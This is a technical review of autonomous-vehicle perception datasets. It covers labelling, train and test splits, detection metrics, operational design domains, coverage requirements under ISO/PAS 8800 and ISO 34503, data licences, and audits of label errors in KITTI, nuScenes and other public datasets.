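# Driving datasets for autonomous vehicle perception: quality, distribution, naturalness, and the standards and licensing that could govern them

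## How driving data are used and what can be wrong with them

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driving, at least under stated conditions. Its perception component turns sensor readings into a description of the road, the objects on it and their motion. *A Survey of Deep Learning Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (Grigorescu, Cocias and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design as a pipeline in which perception comes first, followed by route planning, behaviour decisions and motion control. Other designs use one network that maps sensor readings directly to driving commands. In a pipeline, an early error carries through to the later stages, which cannot plan around a pedestrian that perception missed.

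Perception software learns from recorded driving. Engineers drive a car fitted with sensors through traffic, people or programs label what the recordings contain, and training adjusts a neural network's internal values until its output is close to those labels. Developers then use other recordings to measure how well the network performs. Faults in the training data make the system worse, while faults in the test data mislead the people who decide whether it is good enough.

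### One pedestrian, from the street to the test

A car recording nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, carried six cameras, five radars and one lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). Camera images record colour and texture but degrade in darkness, rain, fog and glare (Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets*). Lidar gives precise positions in three dimensions, as a cloud of points that thins out with distance. Radar gives distance and relative speed in most weather, but little detail of shape. The cameras take 12 images a second while the lidar turns 20 times a second, so each camera fires as the lidar beam crosses the middle of its view, which puts a pedestrian in nearly the same position in the image and the point cloud.

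In nuScenes, annotators then label the pedestrian in two frames per second. In each frame, they place a box around her with a position, width, length, height and heading, and they add a category (pedestrian) and attributes such as her pose. They keep labelling her as long as at least one lidar or radar point falls on her. A scene lasts 20 seconds, so she can receive about 40 boxes. Engineers call these labels ground truth because they treat them as the correct answer.

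A dataset can have far more labels than people, because the same person is labeled again in each frame. The Waymo Open Dataset, from the robotaxi company Waymo, has labels on ten frames per second. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) reports 2.8 million pedestrian boxes in the dataset's lidar data for about 23,000 tracked pedestrians, and 67,000 cyclist boxes for 620 tracked cyclists. For many safety questions, the number of boxes matters less than the number of encounters, where an encounter is one meeting between the vehicle and a road user, however many frames record it.

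A frame together with its labels makes a training example. In the simplest case that Grigorescu and colleagues describe, training searches for the network values θ that minimise

Σ (R(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ is a recorded sample, yᵢ its label and R(xᵢ; θ) the network's output for that sample. The formula treats every label as true. If annotators habitually place boxes half a metre too far left, the network with the lowest error is one that does the same.

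The same frame can serve as a test case instead, provided that the developers keep it out of training. They compare the network's output with the woman's box and count a success or a failure. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), which works from ISO/PAS 8800, a guideline for AI in road vehicles, describes the usual division of a dataset. The network learns from the training set. Developers compare versions and choose settings on the validation set, and use the test set only to measure performance. They need a separate test set because the version that scores best on the validation set does so partly by luck on those particular scenes, so its score there overstates its performance.

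Waymo Open has 798 training, 202 validation and 150 test scenes, and Sun and colleagues took the test scenes from a separate geographical area. Splitting the data by whole scenes also helps prevent leakage, which is overlap between training and test data. If one frame of a pedestrian were in the training set and the frame a tenth of a second later were in the test set, a model could score well by remembering the first frame.

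### Scoring a detector

A detection is a system's report that an object of a certain kind is at a certain place. To score it, the tester needs a rule for when it matches a label. One common rule uses the area shared by the detected and labelled boxes, divided by the total area they cover. Pedestrians have such small footprints that a slightly misplaced box may share no area with the label. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues instead use the distance between the two boxes' centres on the ground, and they score every system with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. A detection 80 centimetres off fails under the 0.5-metre limit but counts as a match under the other three.

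Suppose that a test set contains 100 labelled pedestrians. The system outputs 90 pedestrian detections, of which 80 match a label.

- Recall is the share of labelled pedestrians that the system found: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- The miss rate is the rest, 20%.
- A false alarm is a detection with no matching label. Here there are 10.
- Precision is the share of detections that were right: 80 of 90, or about 89%.

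Increasing precision usually lowers recall. Each detection has a confidence score, and a developer who discards the less confident detections will usually get fewer false alarms but more misses. Average precision, the main metric on most public leaderboards, summarizes this trade-off in one number, roughly the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. The nuScenes score averages over ten object classes and the four distances, so a good overall score can hide poor results for one class.

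Errors in the labels can make all these figures wrong. If five of the ten false alarms were real pedestrians whom the annotators had overlooked, the system's precision was 85 of 90, about 94%, which is better than its score. Overlooking a pedestrian is more dangerous when both the annotators and the system do it, because the figures don't change and rescoring with the same labels will never reveal the error.

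### The operational design domain

Whether a dataset is good enough depends on where the vehicle will drive. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the range of roads, weather, light, traffic and speeds it is designed for. One ODD might be city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night, without snow. Another might be motorways in dry weather.

*Towards Safer Cities* (Kroth, Martinez and Peters, 2026) applies the idea of an operational design domain (ODD) to datasets. A dataset's "recorded ODD" is everything the sensors captured, and a developer can compare it with the planned vehicle's ODD to find the gaps. The paper uses the example of city trucks, for which low bridges, underpasses and overhanging branches matter. Current perception datasets largely lack these features. Truck sensors also sit higher than car sensors, so the same pedestrian looks different in their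 data. A dataset that works well for a passenger car may therefore be inadequate for a truck on the same street.

### Four faults that people confuse

Developers and critics often speak of "bad data" or "biased data" when they mean quite different things.

- **Wrong labels.** The woman's box is in the wrong place, has the wrong category or does not exist.
- **Missing conditions.** The dataset has no night scenes, say, or no wheelchair users. This is a failure of coverage, which asks whether every condition that matters appears often enough for learning or testing.
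- **Wrong proportions.** Night scenes exist, but their share differs from the share of night driving that the vehicle will do. This is a failure of representativeness.
- **Staged or filtered scenes.** Someone arranged the events for the recording, or chose which recordings to keep, so that the data depart from ordinary traffic. This is a failure of naturalness.

A dataset with accurate labels and good coverage can still give a misleading result if its mix of conditions differs from the mix in deployment. Of Waymo Open's 798 training scenes, 79 were recorded at night, about one in ten. If a perfectly labeled test set likewise had a tenth of its pedestrians at night, and plenty in both conditions, a detector that finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night would have an overall recall of 93.5%. In a taxi service that meets 40% of its pedestrians after dark, the same detector's recall would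 fall to 89%, and its miss rate would rise from 6.5% to 11%.

A tester can easily correct for a mismatch in the mix of day and night driving by reporting results for each separately and weighting them by the service's real mix. Reweighting can't correct for a condition that is missing from the data. Caesar and colleagues list KITTI, the pioneering 2012 dataset, as having neither night nor rain, so it can't show how a detector performs on a wet street at night.

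Unrealistic proportions in a dataset are also not always a fault. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the rarest, and a developer may well add rare objects to a training set on purpose to give the network enough examples. Unrealistic proportions do harm when someone treats the overall score as a forecast of performance on the road.

Naturalness depends on both content (whether people move as they do in traffic, rather than as actors stepping off the kerb on a signal) and frequency (how often each event happens). nuScenes does well on content but badly on frequency. Its 1,000 "interesting" scenes, about five and a half hours in total, were picked by hand from 15 hours of driving on real streets in Boston and Singapore. They were chosen to include dense traffic, ambulances, animals, jaywalkers and situations that might be difficult for an automated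 vehicle. The jaywalkers are real, so the scenes can be used to test whether a detector finds them, but not to estimate how often people jaywalk in Boston.

*CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) is a collection of dashcam video from YouTube. People tend to upload collisions and near misses, so Alam and colleagues searched for long stretches of routine driving and excluded crashes and their aftermath. The result probably resembles an ordinary drive more closely than most web video does, but its crash rate is zero by construction. CROWD has much broader geographical coverage than nuScenes, but its object labels are much weaker because they come from a detection program, and Alam and colleagues warn users not to treat them as manually validated ground truth.

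A dataset can have natural frequencies without being representative of the place where a vehicle will operate. A month of unedited driving in Karlsruhe is natural in both content and frequency, but it is unrepresentative for a taxi service in Phoenix because rain, trams and cyclists appear in it as often as they do in Karlsruhe.

### Public datasets and private ones

Liu and colleagues found 265 driving datasets in their 2024 survey. The table lists six established ones and four large or notable releases of 2025 and 2026. Several figures come from comparisons compiled by Alam and colleagues and by Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026). The year for Zenseact Open follows the citation in *Scenario Understanding of Traffic Scenes Through Large Visual Language Models* (2025).

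| Dataset | Year | Size | Place | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 2012 | 1.5 h labelled, 6 h raw | Karlsruhe | 4 cameras, 1 lidar |
| BDD100K | 2017 (paper 2020) | 100,000 clips, about 1,100 h | New York, San Francisco Bay Area and other US regions | 1 camera |
| nuScenes | 2019 | 1,000 scenes, 5.5 h | Boston, Singapore | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars |
| Waymo Open (perception) | 2019 | 1,150 scenes, 6.4 h; later 2,030 scenes, 11.3 h | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 5 cameras, 5 lidars |
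| Argoverse 2 (sensor) | 2021 | 1,000 scenes, 4.2 to 5.6 h | 6 US cities | 9 cameras, 2 lidars |
| Zenseact Open | 2023 | 9.7 h of video, plus single frames | 14 European countries | 1 camera, 3 lidars |
| NVIDIA PhysicalAI-AV | 2025 | 306,152 clips, about 1,700 h | 25 countries | 7 cameras, 1 lidar, 9 or 10 radars |
| TruckDrive | 2026 | 3,828 sequences, 475,000 frames | US highways | 11 cameras, 10 lidars, 10 radars |
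| KITScenes Multimodal | 2026 | 2,079 scenes, 11.8 h | Karlsruhe, Frankfurt, Sindelfingen | 9 cameras, 7 lidars, 3 radars |
| CROWD | 2026 | 107,407 segments, 36,204 h | 238 countries and territories | 1 camera (dashcams) |

Large driving datasets rarely have dense human labels. Those with careful three-dimensional boxes contain only a few hours of driving. Schwarzkopf and colleagues note that the NVIDIA recordings lack public annotations. NVIDIA does offer boxes for a subset of about 1,100 clips, *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, but these boxes are software estimates.

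Developers hold far more driving data than they publish. NVIDIA trained and evaluated its driving model *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) on 80,000 hours of internal recordings, and its public release is about 2% of that size. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and Abbaspour and colleagues cite more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving for Tesla. These mileages don't show how much data developers use. In the "data flywheel" that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, a developer selects moments when the system erred or a label looked wrong, sends them to annotators, retrains the network and redeploys it. Outsiders mostly see neither the selection nor the labels, so published evidence of faults in driving data comes largely from the small public datasets. It is hard to say to what extent the private datasets share those faults.

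### Two meanings of "licensing"

A vehicle licence is official permission for an automated vehicle to drive, granted on the basis of a test or assessment, like a human driver's licence. A data licence contains the terms on which a dataset's owner lets others use it.

A dataset's licence can conflict with using the data to license vehicles. Anyone may use nuScenes for non-commercial research, but those terms do not cover commercial development. NVIDIA allows commercial use of its data, but only for a licensee's internal development of automated or assisted driving with NVIDIA technology. Its licence expires after 12 months, requires benchmark results on the data to be kept confidential, and forbids using the data to help any public authority enforce rules or regulations. An authority that wanted to base a vehicle licence on a public test with these recordings would first have to negotiate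 a different data licence.

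## Deciding what a dataset must cover

*Challenges in Designing Datasets and Validation for Autonomous Driving* (Uřičář, Hurych and colleagues, 2019) describes how companies typically built a dataset for a production vehicle. A team listed the countries, weather and kinds of object it wanted, recorded video, and picked frames without a systematic rule. It split the frames into training, validation and test sets at random or, at best, with the same mix of classes in each set. After scoring the network, engineers searched the test set for difficult cases and added similar ones to the training set, which gradually fitted the network to the test set.

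No step in this process checked the finished frames against the original list, so a manager could ask for cyclists at night and never learn how many the dataset held. Uřičář and colleagues, who worked at the car-parts supplier Valeo, also objected to freezing the list at the start of a project, because an early list influences which scenes the team records. Safety engineers now try to work from written requirements, each derived from the ODD and specific enough for an outsider to check.

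### From the ODD to a checkable requirement

The first step is to describe the ODD in standard terms. ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, 2023) divides operating conditions into three branches.

- **Scenery** is everything with a fixed location, including special zones such as school zones, types of road, lanes, signs, road surfaces and junctions. A traffic light counts as scenery although its state changes.
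- **Environmental conditions** are weather, particles in the air, light and data connectivity.
- **Dynamic elements** are other road users and the vehicle itself.

Developers must give an objective measure for every attribute they use. If a system can handle only light rain, for example, its ODD should state a limit such as 2.5 millimetres per hour. A broad term includes everything beneath it, so a developer who writes "rainfall" without a limit is claiming that the system can handle rain of any intensity. Attributes can also depend on each other. ISO gives the example of a vehicle with a maximum speed of 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. The vehicle needs less distance to stop at the lower speed, which affects how far away the pedestrians in its rain data need to be.

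A vehicle may encounter conditions outside its ODD, so ISO 34503 calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. For example, a robotaxi that isn't designed for snow may encounter it anyway. Its developer therefore needs some recordings of snow to check that the system recognises it and safely stops driving.

ISO 34503 also requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to find gaps. It doesn't specify how much data to collect, and it treats all attributes as equally important.

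A requirement such as "the dataset shall include enough pedestrians in bad weather" is useless because no dataset can clearly fail it. A checkable version might be:

> The test set shall contain encounters with at least 300 different pedestrians on unlit local roads, in rain of up to 2.5 mm/h as measured by the recording car, at a distance of 30 to 60 metres, with 30% to 70% of the body hidden.

Two reviewers could apply this requirement and get the same count, but they need the measured rain rate, because an annotator's "rain" tag doesn't show whether a scene is above or below the limit. A dataset could still meet the requirement with all 300 pedestrians from one street on one wet evening, so a second requirement should limit how many may come from the same place or drive.

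In the framework Abbaspour and colleagues developed at the chipmaker Qualcomm, reviewers check that each requirement is unambiguous, feasible and verifiable, and that it states only one condition. They also check that it traces back to a safety requirement on the AI system, so that the reason for including it is clear.

### Counting the combinations

Perception often fails when several difficulties coincide, so a developer might want data for every combination of conditions. Suppose that she divides the ODD like this:

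| Factor | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway, primary, distributor, local | 4 |
| Weather | Clear, light rain, heavy rain, snow, fog | 5 |
| Light | Day, low sun, lit night, unlit night | 4 |
| Road user | Pedestrian, wheelchair user, cyclist, motorcyclist, car, lorry or bus | 6 |
| Occlusion (share hidden) | Under 30%, 30–70%, over 70% | 3 |
| Distance | Under 15 m, 15–30 m, 30–60 m, over 60 m | 4 |

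These make 4 × 5 × 4 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 5,760 combinations, or cells. If each cell needs 300 independent examples, the dataset needs 1,728,000.

If a detector missed 1% of the road users in a cell, its chance of finding 300 in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees 300 successes and no misses can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%. This requires independent examples, so the tester counts encounters rather than frames.

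The grid has 960 cells for cyclists alone, which is more than the 620 cyclists tracked in Waymo Open's lidar data.

One encounter can fill more than one cell, since a car that approaches a pedestrian from far away passes through all four distance bands. In the best case, 432,000 encounters would be enough. But ordinary driving doesn't spread encounters evenly across the cells. The cells for cars on clear days will be filled thousands of times over before the first wheelchair user appears on an unlit road in fog, so a fleet would have to record far more than 432,000 encounters.

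The number of cells also depends on how the developer defines the grid. If she adds one more factor with two values, such as a dry or wet road surface, the total doubles to 11,520.

### Shortening the list

**Excluding impossible cells.** It is safer to remove only cells that physics rules out, such as glare from a low sun in dense fog, than to remove cells because traffic rules forbid them. ISO 34503 describes motorways as roads where the rules ban pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles. Removing pedestrians, wheelchair users and cyclists from motorways would save the developer 720 cells and 216,000 examples, but people do walk there after breakdowns and crashes, and a car that meets them is travelling fast. Removing only the physically impossible cells saves much less.

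Some cells describe situations that can happen but can't be recorded. Uřičář and colleagues give the example of a toddler sitting right behind a car that is about to reverse. A parking system needs to handle this scene, but most countries' laws forbid staging it for a recording. The requirement should stay on the list, with a note that the evidence must come from dummies or simulation, whose realism is open to question.

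**Pairwise coverage.** Software testers often require every pair of values to occur together at least once, but not every full combination. The grid has 279 such pairs, including "cyclist, heavy rain" and "cyclist, unlit night". Thirty well-chosen cells contain all of them. Thirty is the minimum because six kinds of road user and five kinds of weather make 30 pairs, and each cell contains only one of those. At 300 examples per cell, the developer needs only 9,000 examples.

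She gives up most of the coincidences that worried her, because thirty cells can contain at most 600 of the grid's 1,582 three-way combinations. The dataset might have cyclists in heavy rain by day and cyclists on clear unlit nights, but none in heavy rain on an unlit night. She may lose little if each difficulty weakens the detector separately, but the test will miss the effect if rain and darkness together are much worse than either alone. Pairwise coverage is also easier to achieve in a simulator, where the tester chooses the conditions, than on the road.

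**Ranking by risk.** The developer could instead ask for 300 examples in each of the riskiest tenth of the cells, 60 in each of the next three tenths and 10 in each of the rest. This cuts the total to 311,040 examples, or 18% of the original. But in the cells with only 10 examples, which make up 60% of the grid, ten successes out of ten would only show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 26%.

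The result also depends on who ranks the cells and how. Under ISO 26262, the standard for failures in vehicle electronics, engineers rate a hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. Together, the ratings give a safety level from A to D, or "QM", meaning no special safety measures apply. A hazard with the worst ratings for injury and avoidability gets a D if the situation is very common, but only an A if it is very rare. A developer who copies this scheme will therefore collect the least data on many rare situations, which her training data probably also cover least.

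Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, show another way the ranking can go wrong. They analysed a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads but could switch on in the wrong place if perception misjudged the surroundings. The ISO 26262 analysis rated this problem QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. A second analysis, of harm from the limits of a system working as designed, identified a hazard that could cause severe or life-threatening injuries. A developer who ranked data needs by the first analysis alone would have put this problem at the bottom.

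I am reluctant to rely on any single method. A sensible plan probably combines them by removing the truly impossible cells, covering every pair, and adding full combinations where the hazard analysis indicates a serious risk.

### The data clause of ISO/PAS 8800

The main guideline for this work is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800. "PAS" stands for "publicly available specification", but ISO sells the 172-page text for 227 Swiss francs. Only the opening pages, including the contents and introduction, are free. They list a clause on data that runs from page 62 to page 77 and follows a dataset through six stages:

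1. **Requirements.** Engineers write down what the data must contain, working from the AI system's safety requirements and its ODD.
2. **Design.** They decide where to record, which sensors to use, and which data to take from simulation.
3. **Implementation.** They collect, clean and label the data.
4. **Verification.** They check the dataset against the written requirements.
5. **Validation.** They check whether it is suitable for its intended use.
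6. **Maintenance.** They update it as roads, vehicles and the system change.

A dataset can pass verification but fail validation. For example, it may contain all 300 rainy-night pedestrians on the list of requirements and still be unsuitable because the list left out people with umbrellas.

The longest part of the clause is on dataset safety analysis, the search for ways in which faulty data could lead to harm. It takes up about six pages, more than the last five stages together. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest four established methods:

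- In a **hazard and operability study**, experts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to the data. For pedestrians at night, these might suggest no pedestrians on unlit roads, fewer at long range, or wrong labels on dark clothing. The method finds many kinds of gap but depends on the experts' imagination.
- In **fault tree analysis**, they start from an accident, such as hitting a pedestrian, and work back to possible causes in the data. They can only trace hazards that they have already thought of.
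- In **failure mode and effects analysis**, they start from one step, such as drawing boxes, and ask what would follow if it went wrong. This is thorough but can miss problems that arise from two faults together.
- In **system-theoretic process analysis**, they examine the whole chain of decisions and feedback, including how the developer retrains the network. It can reveal how a change in the traffic makes old data unsafe, but it produces more scenarios than a team can easily handle.

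The guideline also names nine properties that engineers can use to derive further requirements. The short explanations below follow Abbaspour and colleagues.

| Property | Question to answer | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the labels precise enough? | Boxes around cyclists leave out the rear wheel. |
| Completeness | Does the dataset have every condition and data field it needs? | The vehicle will drive at night, but all the scenes are from daytime. |
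| Correctness | Do the data correspond to the real thing? | A person on a bus advertisement has the label "pedestrian". |
| Independence | Are the training and test data separate? | Successive frames of one crossing are in both sets. |
| Integrity | Are the data free of damage from storage or processing? | Compression has erased distant pedestrians. |
| Representativeness | Do the proportions match the ODD? | Most scenes show motorways, but the vehicle will mostly drive in town. |
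| Temporality | Are the data still up to date? | The recordings predate the arrival of electric scooters. |
| Traceability | Can someone reconstruct where the data came from and how developers used them? | Nobody knows which version of the dataset trained the network now in the cars. |
| Verifiability | Can someone check the data objectively? | The label "heavy rain" rests on an annotator's impression. |

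Abbaspour and colleagues looked for evidence of these properties in the documentation of nine datasets, studies and tools. For KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open they found explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. Dataset papers often call their data "diverse" without stating a target for coverage, so a reader can't tell whether the data met one.

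These ratings measure documentation and are weak evidence of the quality of the data. The rating for Waymo Open also looks too harsh, because Abbaspour and colleagues found no evidence of independence even though the dataset has geographically separate test scenes.

The guideline is likely to change. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and in October it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will set general requirements and leave the details specific to machine learning to later parts. ISO began work on a separate document, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, in June 2026.

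### Where the numbers come from

A case study by Abbaspour and colleagues shows how engineers can test a dataset against its requirements, using the example of semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a category to every pixel of an image. One requirement is that the training and validation sets contain at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. A set of 11,000 annotated images passes, while a set of 9,000 fails. A set of 11,000 also fails if annotators have finished only 9,500, which reveals a fault in the labelling process that counting images alone would miss.

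Another requirement allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden. When the engineers test values around this limit, 69.9% and 70.0% pass and 70.1% fails. A recorded value of 70.0% also fails if the annotator measured it incorrectly.

Finally, the engineers use their experience to guess at errors that the written requirements don't cover. They choose shadows and add simulated scenes with difficult shadows to the test data. The paper first describes the danger as a network that mistakes shadows for obstacles, and later as pedestrians hidden by high-contrast light. The first is a false alarm and the second is a missed detection, so they need different test scenes. The added scenes provide evidence about the system only after someone runs the network on them.

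The tests are easy to repeat, but the case study starts from the dataset requirements and doesn't derive them from a stated safety goal. Reviewers are supposed to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, yet the paper gives no calculation, and 10,000 images of an empty motorway at noon would meet the count requirement. The occlusion limit is also questionable. It may exclude pedestrians whom annotators can't label reliably, but someone stepping out from behind a van is more than 70% hidden at first, when early detection helps most. A dataset with no partly hidden pedestrians would also meet the limit.

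A developer can derive part of a threshold from a safety goal. Suppose the goal is to avoid hitting pedestrians on unlit local roads at 50 km/h. If the car takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs about 31 metres to stop. The system must therefore detect pedestrians from at least that far away, and the data must include pedestrians in the 30-to-60-metre band. To show that the system misses at most 1% of them, the developer needs 300 independent encounters without a miss, or about 470 with one miss. To show that it misses at most 0.1%, she needs about 3,000 without a miss, and meeting the same standard across the whole grid would take more than 17 million examples.

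The developer cannot choose between 1% and 0.1% from physics or statistics alone. The choice depends on whether another sensor would catch the miss, how often such encounters happen, and how much risk people will accept. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues list several principles for setting acceptable risk, such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver, but in their hands-off example they simply assume that the risk is above the acceptable level. The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 explains that AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for the guideline to set detailed requirements for making the remaining risk acceptably low. The developer therefore has to choose the figure herself and defend it in the safety case, the structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use.

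## Checking the labels

A test on 300 pedestrians can show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians only if the labels include those who are hard to see. ISO/PAS 8800 lists accuracy and correctness among the properties of a dataset, but the developer has to measure them. Audits of well-known public datasets have found many errors.

### How people and programs label

Labels in driving data include boxes, which can be two- or three-dimensional, as well as masks and tracks. A mask marks the exact pixels or lidar points that belong to an object, and a track gives the object the same identity from frame to frame.

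Annotators usually label in small steps. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled KITTI, the street-scene dataset Cityscapes and two general image collections in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*. Three annotators in turn marked every object of a class with a dot, each adding any that earlier annotators had missed. Two annotators then drew or corrected a tight box around each marked object, and at least eleven voted on its class. The votes form a "soft label", so 8 votes out of 11 for "pedestrian" give a probability of 73%. In KITTI, each annotator spent about 7 seconds on a box, and eleven votes took about 18 seconds in total.

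Automatic labellers don't have to run in real time, so they can use large models and later frames. *AmodalBox* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a labeller that first outlines an object in the camera images and collects the lidar points inside the outline. A second model generates a complete three-dimensional shape from the frame in which the object looks largest. The labeller then aligns this shape with the lidar points and fits a box around it, so it can box a whole bus even when the lidar has hit only one corner. For a parked vehicle, it combines lidar points from many frames. Labelling the 700 nuScenes training scenes took about 50 hours on four processors.

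Many companies combine the two methods: a model proposes boxes and people correct them. Simulated scenes need neither, because the simulator supplies the labels.

### What audits have found

Missed objects are the most common error when auditors count everything visible. The table shows what Penquitt and colleagues found, as a percentage of the original number of labels. "All" means every object whose class most annotators agreed on. "Large and clear" means objects at least 40 pixels tall with at least 80% agreement.

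| Dataset | Objects | Missing | Misplaced box | Wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | All | 22,710 (57.4%) | 7,167 (18.1%) | 1,026 (2.6%) |
| KITTI | Large and clear | 961 (2.4%) | 2,174 (5.5%) | 479 (1.2%) |
| Cityscapes | All | 5,249 (8.4%) | 2,385 (3.8%) | 85 (0.1%) |
| Cityscapes | Large and clear | 2,229 (3.6%) | 1,318 (2.1%) | 56 (0.1%) |

KITTI's error rate depends on which objects are counted. Its creators marked some regions "don't care" and deliberately left the objects in them unlabelled, so a missing label there isn't an error. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, covered 1,497 KITTI images with 896 pedestrian labels. Outside the "don't care" regions, and counting only people at least 25 pixels tall, it found 228 unlabelled pedestrians and 156 badly fitting boxes. With the "large and clear" limits, it found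 42 unlabelled pedestrians and 87 badly fitting boxes. With no limits on size or region, it found 683 unlabelled pedestrians.

Experts reviewed 600 random KITTI images from the 2026 project. They estimated that the original labels missed 41.5% of all visible objects, including those in "don't care" regions, and that the corrected labels still missed 11.6%.

A rotating lidar takes about a tenth of a second to scan its surroundings, but a dataset usually gives all the boxes in a frame the same time. A car on a motorway travels 3 metres in that time. A box drawn around the car's lidar points shows where the car was when the beam hit it, which may not be where it was at the stated time. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) checked ten sequences each from Argoverse 2 and the truck dataset MAN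 TruckScenes. Boxes on moving objects were misplaced by up to 2.5 metres, mostly along the direction of travel, and the errors were no smaller for nearby objects than for distant ones. The ten Argoverse sequences were the fastest in the dataset, so the average error across the whole dataset is probably smaller.

Some error in a box's position is unavoidable. In KITTI, the lidar often hits only the near side or one corner of a car, so the annotator has to estimate its length (*Labels Are Not Perfect*, 2020). In *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021), twelve experienced labellers relabelled parts of Waymo Open three times. Their boxes overlapped the public ones by about 81% in three dimensions and 88% seen from above. For a car 4.5 metres long, a box of the right size placed about 29 centimetres too far forward would give an 88% overlap. The comparison left out objects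 without a matching box, so it doesn't show how many the labellers missed.

At least 5.69% of the lidar points in the nuScenes validation set are mislabeled, according to earlier work cited in *An Experimental Study of SOTA LiDAR Segmentation Models* (2025). The study removed such points from the training data but kept them in the validation data, and gives this as a reason for its low scores.

**Missing and broken tracks.** *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) reports errors in 32 of 46 scenes from a dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft, although a leading vendor had labelled and vetted the scenes. Some vehicles left unlabelled were moving and within 20 metres of the car. Gaps in the middle of a track seem much rarer, as the search found only one. They still matter for counting encounters, because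 a pedestrian whose track breaks in two can be counted as two people.

Datasets have different labelling rules, so annotators can follow their instructions perfectly and still produce labels that conflict with another dataset's. KITTI, for example, gives seated people a separate class, so a developer who merges it with a dataset that labels them as pedestrians gets contradictory labels. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling policy for KITTI and had to infer one from the existing labels. Liu and colleagues argue for a standard annotation process.

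New labels can greatly change a benchmark's results. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored an average precision of 78.5% on those labels and 27.3% on the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that can search for any named object, rose from 29.2% to 39.4% and moved from fourth place to first. KITTI is an exception to Penquitt and colleagues' conclusion that rankings stay largely stable across their datasets. RT-DETR's lower score doesn't prove that it is a bad detector, because its training labels left out the objects in "don't care" regions.

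### Finding the errors

The most direct check is double labelling, in which two people label the same frames independently. A reviewer then compares their boxes by overlap and their classes by agreement, and settles the differences. The comparison also gives a rough estimate of how many objects both missed. If one annotator finds 90 pedestrians, the other finds 80, and 75 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 90 × 80 / 75 = 96. Together they found 95, so they probably both missed one. This assumes that their misses are independent, but a pedestrian half hidden by a van is hard for both to see, so the true number is likely to be higher.

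In the 2025 KITTI audit, Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling created more errors than it removed. Eleven people answered the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?" for each box, which introduced several hundred errors. Results improved when annotators answered separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing, and disputed cases received extra votes.

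A reviewer can run a trained detector over the labelled images and first check the places where its detections differ most from the labels. The simplest version sorts detections without a matching label by the detector's confidence. *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection* (Schubert, Kahl and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. A missing label, a wrong class, a misplaced box and a box around empty background should all produce a high loss. Reviewers checked 200 suspected errors per dataset. Up to 71.5% were real in public datasets, and 97% were real in a company's dataset of car parts, where labelling is a much narrower task than in traffic scenes.

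Penquitt and colleagues got weaker results when they tested such methods against all the real errors they had found, whereas Schubert and colleagues had checked only the top of each list. On KITTI, 21% of the cases flagged by loss were errors, and these made up 25% of all the errors. Simply sorting by confidence did better, at 57% and 62%, though part of the gap may be because the loss method had to use a different, older detector. Ranking still greatly reduces the checking needed. Reviewing every unmatched KITTI detection would find almost all the errors but would take about 56 checks for each one, compared with fewer than two when sorting by confidence.

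No ranking of a detector's proposals can reveal an object that the detector never proposes. The 2025 audit found 330 pedestrians with missing or badly fitting labels under its stricter limits. Ranking one detector's proposals could reveal at most 186 of them, and ranking another's could reveal at most 260.

**Physical plausibility.** Real vehicles have ordinary sizes and move smoothly. The program by Kang and colleagues links a detector's boxes over time into tracks, discards those that people have already labelled, and ranks the rest by how typical their volume and speed are. A steady, car-sized track without a human label is probably a car that the annotators missed. On the Lyft data, 69% of the program's top ten suggestions per scene were real errors, compared with 32% to 39% for handwritten rules. In one 15-second scene that auditors had searched completely, it found 18 of 24 missing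 tracks. It also found a motorcycle that an internal audit had missed, which had passed close to the recording car for less than a second.

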